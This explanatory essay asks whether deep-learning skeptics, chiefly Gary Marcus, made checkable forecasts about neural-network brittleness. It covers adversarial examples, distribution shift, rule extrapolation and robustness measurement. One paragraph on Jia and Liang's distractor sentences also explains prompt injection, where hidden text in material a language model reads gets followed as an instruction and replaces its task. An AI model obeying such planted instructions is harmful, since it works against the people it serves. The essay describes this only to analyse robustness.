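# What deep-learning skeptics forecast about brittleness, and whether it was confirmed

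## What brittleness means and what makes a forecast checkable

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind most current systems that recognize images, transcribe speech or produce text. It uses neural networks, programs that learn their behavior from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. Since the 1980s, critics have argued that these networks are unreliable on inputs unlike their training examples. In 2013, researchers reported that small, deliberate changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it, and the critics have since cited this weakness as evidence that they were right. Judging that claim requires knowing what they forecast, and "brittle", the usual word for the problem, covers several kinds of failure that may be largely unrelated.

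Deep-learning skeptics hold that neural networks trained on examples cannot produce reliable general intelligence on their own. The best known is Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, but the complaint is older than his work. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn doubted that the networks of the time could handle the nested structure of sentences, and Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed to a network that gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Most skeptics want to add to deep learning rather than abandon it. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, called it "one tool among many". Some researchers outside this group, such as the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whom Marcus (2020) quotes in *The Next Decade in AI*, also think current methods generalize poorly beyond their training data.

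### Learning from examples and reasoning by rule

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train a network to read handwritten digits, a programmer collects thousands of scanned digits, each labeled with the right answer. The pixels of a scan set the values of the input units, signals pass through one or more hidden layers, and ten output units, one for each digit, give the result. The weights start out random, so the first results are worthless. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the outputs mostly match the labels, although nobody has written rules for recognizing the digits.

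Marcus describes the network as learning a mapping from inputs to outputs. It works well on a new input that is close enough to the training examples for the network to interpolate between them. Large training sets help because they leave fewer gaps between examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton started the current boom in 2012 with a network that had 60 million adjustable numbers. It learned from roughly a million photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures.

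In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules that operate on symbols and variables. A rule such as y = x + 2 holds for every number x, including numbers nobody has ever tried. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis, was a collection of rules, each with a pattern to match against the facts of the case and an action to carry out if the pattern matched. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines symbolic AI with neural networks. Marcus counts the Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combines a symbolic search through possible moves with neural networks that estimate how good each position is. AlphaGo plays worse when it uses the networks without the search.

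"Brittle" was a common complaint about symbolic programs before it became one about neural networks. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) applied the word to expert systems, which are programs like MYCIN that encode a specialist's knowledge. He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually did not detect their own limits. MYCIN scored about as well as experts in bacterial disease when used as intended. But for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died long before then because the program had no rule about treating the diarrhea.

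Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness in the face of unforeseen problems as one of two major limitations on large software, and they set out to fix it with an enormous store of everyday facts. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on the same project, also attributes the brittleness of expert systems mainly to a lack of common sense, such as the knowledge that inanimate objects do not get diseases. Marcus concedes that symbolic systems by themselves have often proved brittle, though their builders had far less data and computing power than researchers have now. A neural network's brittleness is therefore not by itself an argument for symbolic systems.

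### Four failures with one name

In the current debate, brittleness usually means failing on an input that seems to a person almost the same as inputs the system handles well. At least four kinds of failure fit that description.

A network may fail to extend a rule to new cases. In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output. Every training number was even, so the last digit was always 0. The networks learned to copy those numbers and some new even ones, but they failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, a network returned 1110, which is 14. The output unit for the last digit had only been trained to produce a 0, and what the network had learned about the other digits did not carry over to it. Extra hidden units and layers made no difference. Marcus used the term "training space" for the region around the training examples within which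 the networks could generalize.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, with no attacker involved. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the eye photographs because staff had taken them in poor light. Shift is especially damaging when a model has learned a shortcut. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the textbook example of a model that has learned to predict "cow" from grass and so fails when the cow is standing somewhere else.

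An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. A model has adversarial vulnerability if an attacker can find such inputs for it. Marcus cites real stop signs, lightly defaced, that a vision system classified as speed limit signs, though any driver would still have read them correctly. The attacker looks for the change that does the most harm, whereas bad light in a clinic is an accident.

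Inserted text can also mislead language systems. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested this on programs that answer questions about a short passage. One program correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. When Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the program's answer changed to Jeff Dean. Marcus reports that average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. In prompt injection, a more recent problem, someone hides a sentence in material that a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Jia and Liang's sentence only supplied a plausible wrong answer, while an injected instruction can replace the whole task, so a model that ignores distractors may still be vulnerable to injection.

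### Why each failure needs its own evidence

Marcus regards many of these problems, including vulnerability to fooling, as extensions of a fundamental one, the difficulty of generalizing outside the training space. If he is right, a discovery about any one of them supports his view of them all. Most technical work treats them separately. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) distinguishes robustness to attacks from robustness to natural changes, and there is experimental evidence that improving one can reduce the other.

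Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied twenty image classifiers built with adversarial training, a defense that trains a model on images altered to fool it. They compared these with ordinary classifiers on two further sets of pictures. ObjectNet shows household objects in people's homes, at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-C adds noise or blur to ordinary ImageNet photographs but leaves every object in its usual setting. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal pictures, so the researchers accounted for that. The adversarially trained models still did worse than the ordinary ones on ObjectNet, but not on ImageNet-C.

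The likely reason is that these models relied more on backgrounds. A classifier might recognize a water bird by its shape or by the water behind it. If it uses only the shape, an attacker can concentrate the whole permitted change there, but if it also uses the water, the attacker has to spread that change over more of the picture. Training against attacks therefore favors using both, which makes the classifier more likely to mistake a land bird over water for a water bird.

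Moayeri and colleagues derive the effect in a simple linear model, where an attacker adds ε‖θ‖ to the prediction error. Here ε is the attacker's budget and ‖θ‖ measures the size of the model's weights. If a model puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, the size, measured as ordinary length, is 1. Splitting that weight into 0.5 on each of two features that carry identical information leaves every prediction the same but reduces the length to about 0.71. The attacker then does less damage, provided the budget limits the combined size of all the changes. If the budget limits each feature separately, the relevant size is the sum of the weights, which is still 1, so splitting helps only if the background feature has a larger scale. The tests on real images fit this fairly well, since reliance on backgrounds grew most under the combined limit. In one network trained under that limit, replacing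 matching backgrounds with random ones cut accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, against 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

In other results, the two kinds of robustness improve together. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that resistance to attack often carried over to kinds of data absent from training, including in a medical setting. According to the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a model that becomes harder to attack also becomes provably more robust to random noise. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that attack resistance helped with some natural shifts, but also that robustness to artificial changes often behaved differently from robustness to natural ones. Because the link exists in some settings and reverses in others, anyone who argues from one failure to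 another, such as from misclassifying blurred photographs to failing to copy odd numbers, has to show that the two are linked in that case.

### Measuring resistance to attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may change each one within a stated limit. If a model labels 95 of 100 unaltered images correctly, its ordinary accuracy is 95%. An attacker may then alter every image, but may not change any pixel by more than 3% of the full brightness range. If the model still labels 60 images correctly, its robust accuracy is 60%. The 40 failures are the 35 images that the model labeled correctly before the attack and the five that it got wrong from the start, which count because the attacker can leave them unchanged. Formally, an image x with true label y counts as a success only if f(x + δ) = y for every permitted change δ, where f is the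 model.

An attacker can try many changes but not every possible one, and a better attacker might make the model misclassify another 20 images, lowering the figure to 40% with no change to the model. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. The figure also means little without the limit on how much pixels may change, since the same model might score 85% with a limit of 1% and zero with a limit of 10%.

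Distribution shift has no equally tidy measure. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* points out that the attacker's problem can be stated formally, while performance on unfamiliar data in general is a more abstract idea. Researchers therefore use particular test sets. Moayeri and colleagues cite a 40 to 45% drop in accuracy when object detectors trained on ImageNet are tested on ObjectNet, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of distribution shift in general.

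### A test for forecasts

Calling a network "brittle" without further detail leaves out most of the claim. Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness always involves a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. One must also specify how large the changes may be and how much loss is tolerable. Far less loss is tolerable in a tool that supports clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

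A forecast of brittleness needs the same details: the systems, the failure and the measure. Because it concerns the future, it also needs a date or condition and a contrast, meaning what people would observe if the forecast were wrong. Here are two invented forecasts.

The vague one reads: "Deep learning will remain brittle in unfamiliar situations."

The precise forecast is that, at the end of 2030, no image classifier trained only on labeled photographs will exceed 80% robust accuracy on the ImageNet test set when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range. If larger training sets fix brittleness, at least one such classifier will exceed 80%.

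| Part | Vague forecast | Precise forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | "Deep learning", of any design or period | Image classifiers trained only on labeled photographs |
| Failure | Any of the four | Adversarial examples within a 3% limit per pixel |
| Measure | None | Robust accuracy on ImageNet, with a line at 80% |
| Date or condition | None | End of 2030 |
| Contrast | None | At least one classifier above 80% |

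The defaced stop sign, the eye photographs from Thailand and the copying network's 14 would each confirm the vague forecast. It is hard to think of a result that would count against it, because if a system did well, a defender could say that its inputs weren't unfamiliar enough. The forecast may still be true, and an engineer might be wise to heed it. But it earns its author less credit than the precise forecast would, which could have failed.

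Most real forecasts fall between these two, with some parts present and others missing. The contrast matters most. A forecast has to name a result that the skeptics expect and their opponents do not, because even an exact forecast proves nothing if everyone expected the same outcome. The date of writing matters too. Marcus discussed the defaced stop signs in a 2018 paper, a year after the experiment, so they can illustrate his theory but cannot count as something that paper predicted. Fitting a theory to a known fact is called accommodation, and it is usually much easier than prediction.

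## Four verdicts on the skeptics' record

Marcus maintains that he predicted deep learning's failures rather than just explaining them afterwards. His supporters agree that he identified an underlying defect in 1998 and that it led to many later failures. Some researchers reply that the field already knew about the defect, or that he described it too vaguely to deserve credit. Optimists about scaling (making models larger and training them on more data) point out that new models keep succeeding on examples that old ones got wrong. One could also accept that the weakness is real and lasting but deny that it supports the skeptics' theory, because other kinds of learning system have it too. Nearly all of this argument concerns Marcus, the most prolific skeptic and the one who has most often assessed his own predictions.

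### One cause for many failures

Marcus made the claim most plainly in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), a Nautilus essay in which he wrote that his criticism had had "lasting predictive value". His example was the experiments with number-copying networks he published in 1998. He wrote that twenty years later, work by Brenden Lake, Marco Baroni and Yoshua Bengio showed that the result still held for more modern networks.

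According to Marcus's theory of the training space, networks, unlike people, cannot apply a rule to cases far from any they have seen, so they will fail at any task that requires this ability. The argument applies equally to arithmetic, language and vision, which is why Marcus can count failures in all three as confirmations. If he is right, he used a few experiments with toy networks to predict where far larger systems would fail decades later.

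As Marcus was finishing his essay, he came across a study by Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and colleagues showing that standard image classifiers often failed on everyday objects in unusual positions. An overturned school bus, for example, was labeled a snowplow. They concluded that networks can fail on natural inputs unlike their training data, without any attacker. Marcus noted that he had given the same reason for doubting networks in 1998. He also listed adversarial examples as evidence of deep learning's limits, along with weak reasoning and poor language comprehension. The school bus fits his theory better than adversarial examples do, because few training photographs show a bus on its side, while an adversarial image may differ from a correctly labeled photograph by less than the eye can see.

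In 2024 Marcus restated the theory in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, writing that machine learning is "lousy at outliers". He cited a crash between an automated car and an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that the car's system had not trained on pictures of overturned double trailers and so could not identify it. Marcus argued that a driver needs a general rule against running into big things, and that networks have no good way of acquiring one. He wrote that his theory "has basically held true ever since" the 1990s and that it had made his predictions "eerily accurate".

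He later told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that the 1998 experiments were early examples of what people now call distribution shift. The new term connects the old result to more kinds of failure, but it also makes the theory easier to fit to failures after the fact, since almost any mistake can be called an outlier once a system has made it.

Marcus's best recent evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight. In 2025, researchers at Apple gave the puzzle to reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Anthropic's model Claude solved the seven-disc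 version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc one.

Random errors would not produce such a steep fall. A model that gets through 127 moves 80% of the time would, at the same error rate per move, get through 255 about 64% of the time. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple paper, said that even giving the models the algorithm did not help. Marcus wrote that the paper echoed the argument he had been making since 1998. It may, but longer solutions are also harder to keep track of, and these figures alone do not separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliarity.

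In March 2024 Marcus also reviewed about twenty statements from his own 2022 article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He judged most of them still true and none false, and concluded in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that the article was "right on the money". He granted that progress had been immense and said he would slightly soften the title. Many of the statements described the systems of 2022, such as the claim that they often made stupid errors. If such a description still holds two years later, it shows that the problem has lasted, but it is weaker evidence of foresight unless the author also said in advance how common the errors would be by then.

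The economist Tyler Cowen called Marcus "always wrong". Marcus replied in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that scaling had run out, as he had said it would, and that all 25 of his predictions for 2025 seemed to be on track. That August, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, that a backlash against AI was validating Marcus. The article followed the launch of GPT-5, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had "totally screwed up", and Altman's own talk of a bubble. Neither has much to do with brittleness, since a company can bungle the launch of a good product and investors can overpay for a technology that works.

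In January 2026, Marcus claimed further vindication in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*. Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's founders and a long-standing opponent of symbolic methods, had joined a company that sounded neurosymbolic to Marcus. LeCun's choice shows what one leading researcher now thinks is worth trying, but only results from the company's systems could establish that the approach works.

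### Credit for old news

The complaint that Marcus deserves little credit dates from 2018, though that year's quarrel was at first mostly about something else. On January 2, Marcus published a critique of deep learning listing ten problems. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) covered it favorably the next day, and its writer was "tempted to agree" that deep learning was no silver bullet.

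Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, was less impressed. He called Marcus's article disappointing because it barely addressed deep learning's accomplishments, such as translation, in a tweet reproduced in The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works*. It was the first of at least ten, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash*. Marcus had described networks as learning mappings from inputs to outputs, and Dietterich objected that they learn representations too. He said that a translation network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and then generates the translation, and that it did this better than any symbolic program had. LeCun wrote that Dietterich was "exactly right". He also suggested that Marcus was confusing deep learning with supervised learning, which is training on labeled examples, and said Marcus had made "exactly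 zero" valuable recommendations.

Dietterich and LeCun complained that the paper was unfair and unhelpful. In the tweets that Synced quotes, neither said that researchers already knew what Marcus was telling them. LeCun's point about supervised learning matters for judging forecasts, because if the failures come from training on labeled examples, a deep network trained in some other way might avoid them, and a forecast about "deep learning" in general would be too broad.

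Synced also reports that others had similar doubts before the paper came out. At a conference in October 2017, LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton agreed that deep-learning research was no longer advancing quickly. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued that machines could not reach human-level intelligence if they ignored cause and effect.

The argument over credit broke out in November 2018, after Bengio told an interviewer that researchers needed to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality. Marcus shared the interview and remarked that he had been saying much the same since 2012. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, reportedly replied, "Saying it louder ≠ saying it first." Marcus reportedly insisted that he had said it first. He was more careful in his Nautilus essay, where he wrote that his 2012 New Yorker piece was the earliest warning he knew of that deep learning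 alone would not be a panacea, but that he could be wrong. LeCun held that anyone may criticize, but that credit for a solution goes to people who propose one.

Even if Lipton was right that everybody already knew this, Marcus's point would still be true, and he would lose only his claim to priority. His best reply is that prominent researchers did not write as if they knew it. In 2016 Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu, suggested that AI could do, now or in the near future, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Marcus also complained that a 2015 review of deep learning in Nature by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton acknowledged almost none of the method's limits, although the three did write that major progress would come from combining it with complex reasoning. Ng's claim is the more useful evidence, because a checkable forecast needs a contrasting view, and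 Ng was well placed to judge and expected the opposite.

More recently, critics have complained that Marcus's claims are too safe. In a March 2026 Hacker News discussion, mirrored on frontpage, one commenter wrote that even "the biggest AI hype people" accept that prompt injection works and that language models hallucinate, or state invented things as fact. Another accused Marcus of attaching "obvious incontestable claims" to unfalsifiable predictions of collapse. The commenters are pseudonymous and offer no evidence of what most researchers believed, but if they are right, these claims don't distinguish Marcus's views from those of optimists. The objection applies more to his recent writing than to what he wrote when optimists like Ng were forecasting something different.

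### Repaired in the next model

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted in 2022 that the many flaws of the image generator DALL-E would soon disappear. His evidence was that later versions of OpenAI's GPT language models had fixed most of the mistakes on Marcus's lists. In a reply that Alexander (2022) quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that for any given example "the probability of a correct answer has gone up", at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

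Marcus then answered a second time. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 228*, Marcus was unhappy that Alexander had described him as thinking GPT's performance "proves" something about the whole approach. The correction is fair, but if failures are only evidence of a deep defect, not proof, then repairs are the same kind of evidence against it.

The two men therefore agreed about the trend and disagreed about what it meant. A list of failures cannot settle the matter by itself, because it need not show how hard the failures were to find. A critic who wants fifteen failures would need to ask about 38 questions if the model gets 40% wrong, and about 1,500 if it gets 1% wrong, but the two lists would look much the same. A set of new questions, chosen before anyone knows how the model will do on them, would show whether the error rate had fallen. It would not show that the worst cases had gone,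 and those are what matter to someone whose system faces an attacker.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated the argument in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), which describes a cycle in Marcus's criticism. In January 2020 Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and called them a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3 got most of them right, so Marcus published 15 problems that GPT-3 could not solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Todd wrote that by February 2025 Marcus was criticizing errors that the best models no longer made. Marcus had tested the free version of ChatGPT, and according to Todd the paid model o1 made none of the same mistakes.

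Todd tested o1 informally by putting Marcus's questions to it himself, and he acknowledged that its answers probably still contained some errors. He also agreed with Marcus that agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were not yet working well. A common problem with such tests is that companies may train new models on failures that critics have publicized, which can make an old list of questions easier without any improvement in general ability. This can hardly explain o1's correct answers, because OpenAI had released it before Marcus published his latest questions.

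Todd and Marcus disagree about what the success of reasoning models shows. Todd regards o1 as fundamentally a language model with a lot of extra reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. That would make its success evidence in favor of deep learning. Marcus drew the opposite conclusion in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He had said in 2022 that pure language models would need new techniques, and he argued that the reasoning models used them. He also counted it as a win for neurosymbolic methods that R1, a similar model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used a "rule-based reward system" to check some kinds of answer.

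Marcus had recommended hybrids in 2022, so he did not invent that standard afterwards. But the rules in R1 check answers during training, and the trained network answers without them. Whether that makes R1 a hybrid depends on how loosely one uses the word. One of the Hacker News commenters used it even more loosely, arguing that today's coding agents, which pair a language model with ordinary programs that run and check its work, are exactly the hybrids Marcus wants. He faulted Marcus for not seeing this. If any useful combination of networks and ordinary software counts as a hybrid, hardly any success of deep learning could count against the skeptics.

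Marcus has sometimes said what would prove him wrong. *Gary Marcus*, an index of Alexander's posts, includes Alexander's account of a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk. Musk had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most mental tasks, might arrive before 2029. Marcus listed five things he thought an AI could not do before then and agreed to admit he was wrong if one did them. Unlike a list of current mistakes, the offer has a deadline and a contrast with Musk's view, though it concerns general ability more than brittleness.

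### A weakness that other systems share

Someone can accept that networks are brittle, and that larger ones still are, without accepting that this supports the skeptics. The main reason, from robustness research, is that an attacker can also fool the linear model that Moayeri and colleagues analyzed. That model has no hidden layers and just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

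Suppose a linear model whose weights average 0.01 in size classifies a picture of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction moves the model's total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03, or 3. If the original picture was on the right side of the model's threshold by 2, the model now gets it wrong, though no pixel has changed by more than 3% of the brightness range. Moayeri and colleagues were not judging the skeptics, but their model makes it harder to treat adversarial examples as a problem specific to deep networks.

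Marcus could answer that the example widens his point, because by 2024 he was criticizing current machine learning in general, and a linear model also learns its weights from data. The comparison therefore has to include the symbolic and hybrid systems he prefers. He says symbolic systems "have always been good for outliers". MYCIN's advice about cholera is a counterexample, unless "outlier" means only a new value for a variable that some rule already covers.

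The comparison with people is harder for Marcus, who concedes that many people also make mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* replies that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. It adds that people often fail for lack of memory, an excuse that does not apply to machines with gigabytes of it. This is a reasonable standard for engineers but a weaker argument about causes, because if people fail at the same point, failing there cannot show that a system lacks an ability that people have. Mirzadeh avoids this problem by basing his case on the steps the models write out, which he considers illogical, instead of on their scores.

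### A grading by language models

Alexander and Todd argued from selected lists, and Marcus graded a single article. In March 2026 a developer who posts as davegoldblatt tried to cover everything Marcus had written on Substack since May 2022. The result, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, counted 2,218 testable claims in 474 posts. Claude scored every claim by its own judgment as of March 2. As a more conservative check, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' own documentation.

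The analysis found that Marcus had been right more often than wrong where the evidence could be checked, and that his specific, technical criticisms were his best. Of 120 claims about hallucination, 57% were rated as supported, while 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble were rated as contradicted. In the Hacker News discussion, davegoldblatt wrote that the evidence most strongly contradicted the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that Marcus had made more of them even as the evidence against them grew. The two language models' verdicts matched on security weaknesses and the bubble but differed on borderline cases.

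No person checked the scores. The developer conceded that the data contain no evidence or reasoning for individual verdicts, and called the work closer to a "structured first draft" than a final verdict. The developer also had no good answer to the objection that language models were judging claims about language models. A commenter who looked through the data found that many of the claims scored as supported were vague, obvious or matters of opinion, such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." The method also appears to score each claim separately, so a true remark about hallucination would count in full even if Marcus had used it to support a mistaken forecast of collapse.

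The figures also measure foresight poorly. Another commenter posted two complete entries from the data. One describes the limits of driver-assistance systems, and the other blames Tesla's product names for misleading customers. Neither is a forecast, and the time-horizon field is empty in both. A high score on claims like these would mean that Marcus was often right about conditions at the time he wrote. To measure foresight, a grader would have to pick out the forecasts and record each one's deadline and what other people expected at the time.

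Claims about a crash show why the deadline matters, because a forecast without one can't be proved wrong while the crash might still come. In the March scoring, many of the bubble claims counted as contradicted. In November 2026 Marcus reported in *Marcus on AI* that markets had fallen by $2.5 trillion in one day, and wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped". If it has, some of those claims would score better now, even with no change in how easily a network can be fooled.

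### Where the verdicts part

Some of these verdicts are compatible. A person could believe that the weakness has lasted, that Marcus was right to expect it, and that most researchers expected it too. Evidence that networks are still brittle would therefore count against the optimists about scaling, but it would not settle whether Marcus deserves credit or whether his theory explains the failures. Six points need separate evidence.

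| Point | Favors the skeptics | Counts against them |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and timing | They described the failure precisely before anyone had observed it | They wrote in general terms, or afterwards |
| Persistence | Networks remain easy to fool after years of work on defenses | Defenses or larger models have largely removed the weakness |
| Fate of the named failures | New models fail on new questions of the same kind | New models handle the new questions as well as the published ones |
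| Explanation | Inputs that fool networks lie outside the training space | Such inputs lie close to the training examples, or the errors have another cause |
| Comparison with other systems | Symbolic or hybrid systems resist the same kinds of failure | Other learners, hybrids or people fail in similar ways |
| Credit | The skeptics expected the weakness when leading researchers did not | Researchers in the field already knew of it or found it themselves |

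## What the skeptics wrote about brittleness, and how checkable it was

The skeptics' early texts contain their most exact claims, judged by the five parts of a checkable forecast (systems, failure, measure, date or condition, and contrast). The texts of the 1980s and 1990s are about small networks and describe precisely how they fail. Those written after 2012, when deep learning had become famous, cover far more ground and are harder to check. Marcus credits a 2013 paper with discovering that small changes can fool a deep network, so what he wrote about fooling after that reports a known problem, unless he also said how long the problem would last.

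### Two objections from 1988

The first skeptics were arguing about the human mind rather than about products. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system with a rule for "loves", with one slot for the lover and another for the loved, can produce both thoughts. A network that learns patterns might learn one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn named both the failure and their opponents, the researchers who hoped to explain the mind without symbols. But they didn't say how many such pairs a network had to get right, so if it handled most and missed a few, both sides could claim the result.

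In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince criticized one network, which David Rumelhart and James McClelland had trained to turn English verbs into their past tenses. Rumelhart and McClelland took its success as a sign that children can do the same without learning rules. The network received each verb as a set of overlapping triples of phonetic features and learned which triples in the present tense went with which in the past.

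The network was trained about 190 to 200 times on each of 336 regular verbs and then given 72 test verbs. For six of these, it produced no answer clearly above the background noise. For another eighteen it gave no single correct answer, and Pinker and Prince thought fourteen of those results were quite unlike the mistakes people make. Their list includes "squakt" for "squat", "toureder" for "tour" and "membled" for "mail". Counting the six verbs with no clear answer and these fourteen, the network failed seriously on 20 of 72 verbs, or 28%, although with so few verbs the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

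Pinker and Prince argued that the network failed because it could not represent "any stem". The ordinary rule adds "-ed" to a stem regardless of its sound, but the network had only its responses to the sounds in its training verbs, so a verb made of less familiar sounds could leave it without an answer. This explanation is useful because it indicates which new verbs should cause trouble. Rumelhart and McClelland had written that their model's deficiencies were probably no greater than those of native speakers with comparable experience, and Pinker and Prince replied that no adult says "membled". Still, Pinker and Prince were explaining existing results from a network other people had built.

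They also did not forecast that networks would never learn the past tense. In an exchange that September on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, they denied ever having claimed that such networks could not learn the rule "in principle". Harnad (1988) quoted this denial in *Re: Pinker & Prince Reply* and answered that he had reread the paper and still found it ambiguous. The abstract attributes many of the model's failures to its "connectionist architecture", which seems to criticize all networks of that kind, while the denial limits the criticism to one model. A later network that formed every past tense correctly would be evidence against the first reading but not the second.

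### The identity experiment

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) made the complaint about missing variables precise by defining a network's training space. He treated every input as a list of yes-or-no features. An input is inside the training space if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if that combination of values never did. For example, if the training inputs are 101 and 011, then 111 is inside the training space because each position held a 1 in at least one of them, but 110 is outside because the last position never held a 0.

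Marcus's main test was the copying task, f(x) = x. His networks had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, enough for all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 readily learned to copy them, which shows that a network of that size can represent the copying rule. He then trained networks only on the even numbers. Given 1111111111 (1023), a network returned 1111111110 (1022). Elsewhere, Marcus gives a smaller example of the same error, f(15) = 14.

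The arithmetic of back-propagation shows why. In its simplest form, each training step changes a weight by

Δw = −η · δ · a

where η is the learning rate, δ is the error signal at the receiving end of the connection, and a is the activity of the unit at the sending end. Every even number ends in 0, so the last input unit has an activity of 0 in every training example. For the connections that leave it, Δw is therefore always 0, and they finish training with the random weights they started with. Training has meanwhile pushed the last output unit in one direction only, toward 0. When an odd number arrives, the last input unit switches on for the first time and sends its signal through weights that training never touched, to an output unit that has always had to stay off. Extra hidden units don't help, since none of them received a signal from that input during training either. Marcus later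 added that training the networks beforehand on odd numbers in a different context made no difference.

Marcus wrote that the network's answer is not "wrong" in any absolute sense, because the training examples fit two functions equally well, one that copies every number and one that copies even numbers but subtracts 1 from odd ones. People choose the first, as adults did when he tried the problem on them informally, but the network's answers fit the second. The failure is therefore a mismatch with human judgment, and how bad it looks depends on the scoring. When the network returned 1022 for 1023, it copied nine of the ten binary digits correctly. If it did as well on every odd number, it would score 90% when graded by digit and zero when graded by whole number.

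A second experiment used a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and predicts the next word. Other researchers had cited this design as evidence that a system can keep track of words and their roles without special machinery for variables. Marcus trained one on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People tend to finish with "blicket". The network sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes predicted no word strongly, depending on its random starting weights.

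Marcus also listed tasks on which his argument gave no reason to expect trouble. A network can memorize telephone numbers, or learn tic-tac-toe by rote, since the board has at most 3⁹ (19,683) arrangements. Some motor skills might not require going outside the training space, and reading might not either, if someone found a suitable way to encode words. A theory that separates the tasks networks can manage from those they can't is easier to prove wrong than a general warning.

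By the five-part test, this is the best forecast in the skeptics' record. It covers feedforward networks (the kind in the copying task) and simple recurrent networks, both trained by back-propagation. The predicted failure is that they will not extend a rule, judged against the answer a person would give. The forecast has no date, but it applies under a condition that anyone can verify before running the test, namely that some feature value never occurred in training. The opposing view, held by some researchers, was that such networks could explain human rule-following without rules. The forecast is what the paper's findings imply for networks that Marcus had not tested. He limited it to the class of model that was "currently popular", and allowed that a network built to manipulate symbols might not fail this way.

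Marcus himself pointed out that the definition has a weakness, because whether an input lies inside the training space depends partly on how the network encodes it. Suppose a network has one input unit whose activity is the number itself, one output unit, and a single weight between them. Training on 2, 4 and 6 drives the weight to 1, and the network then returns 15 for 15. The difficulty with odd numbers came from giving each binary digit its own unit. A defender of the forecast could reply that a unit that can hold any number is effectively a variable, so this network already contains some symbolic machinery. That may be right, but then the forecast covers only networks that nobody could describe that way, and someone has to decide which networks those are before the test.

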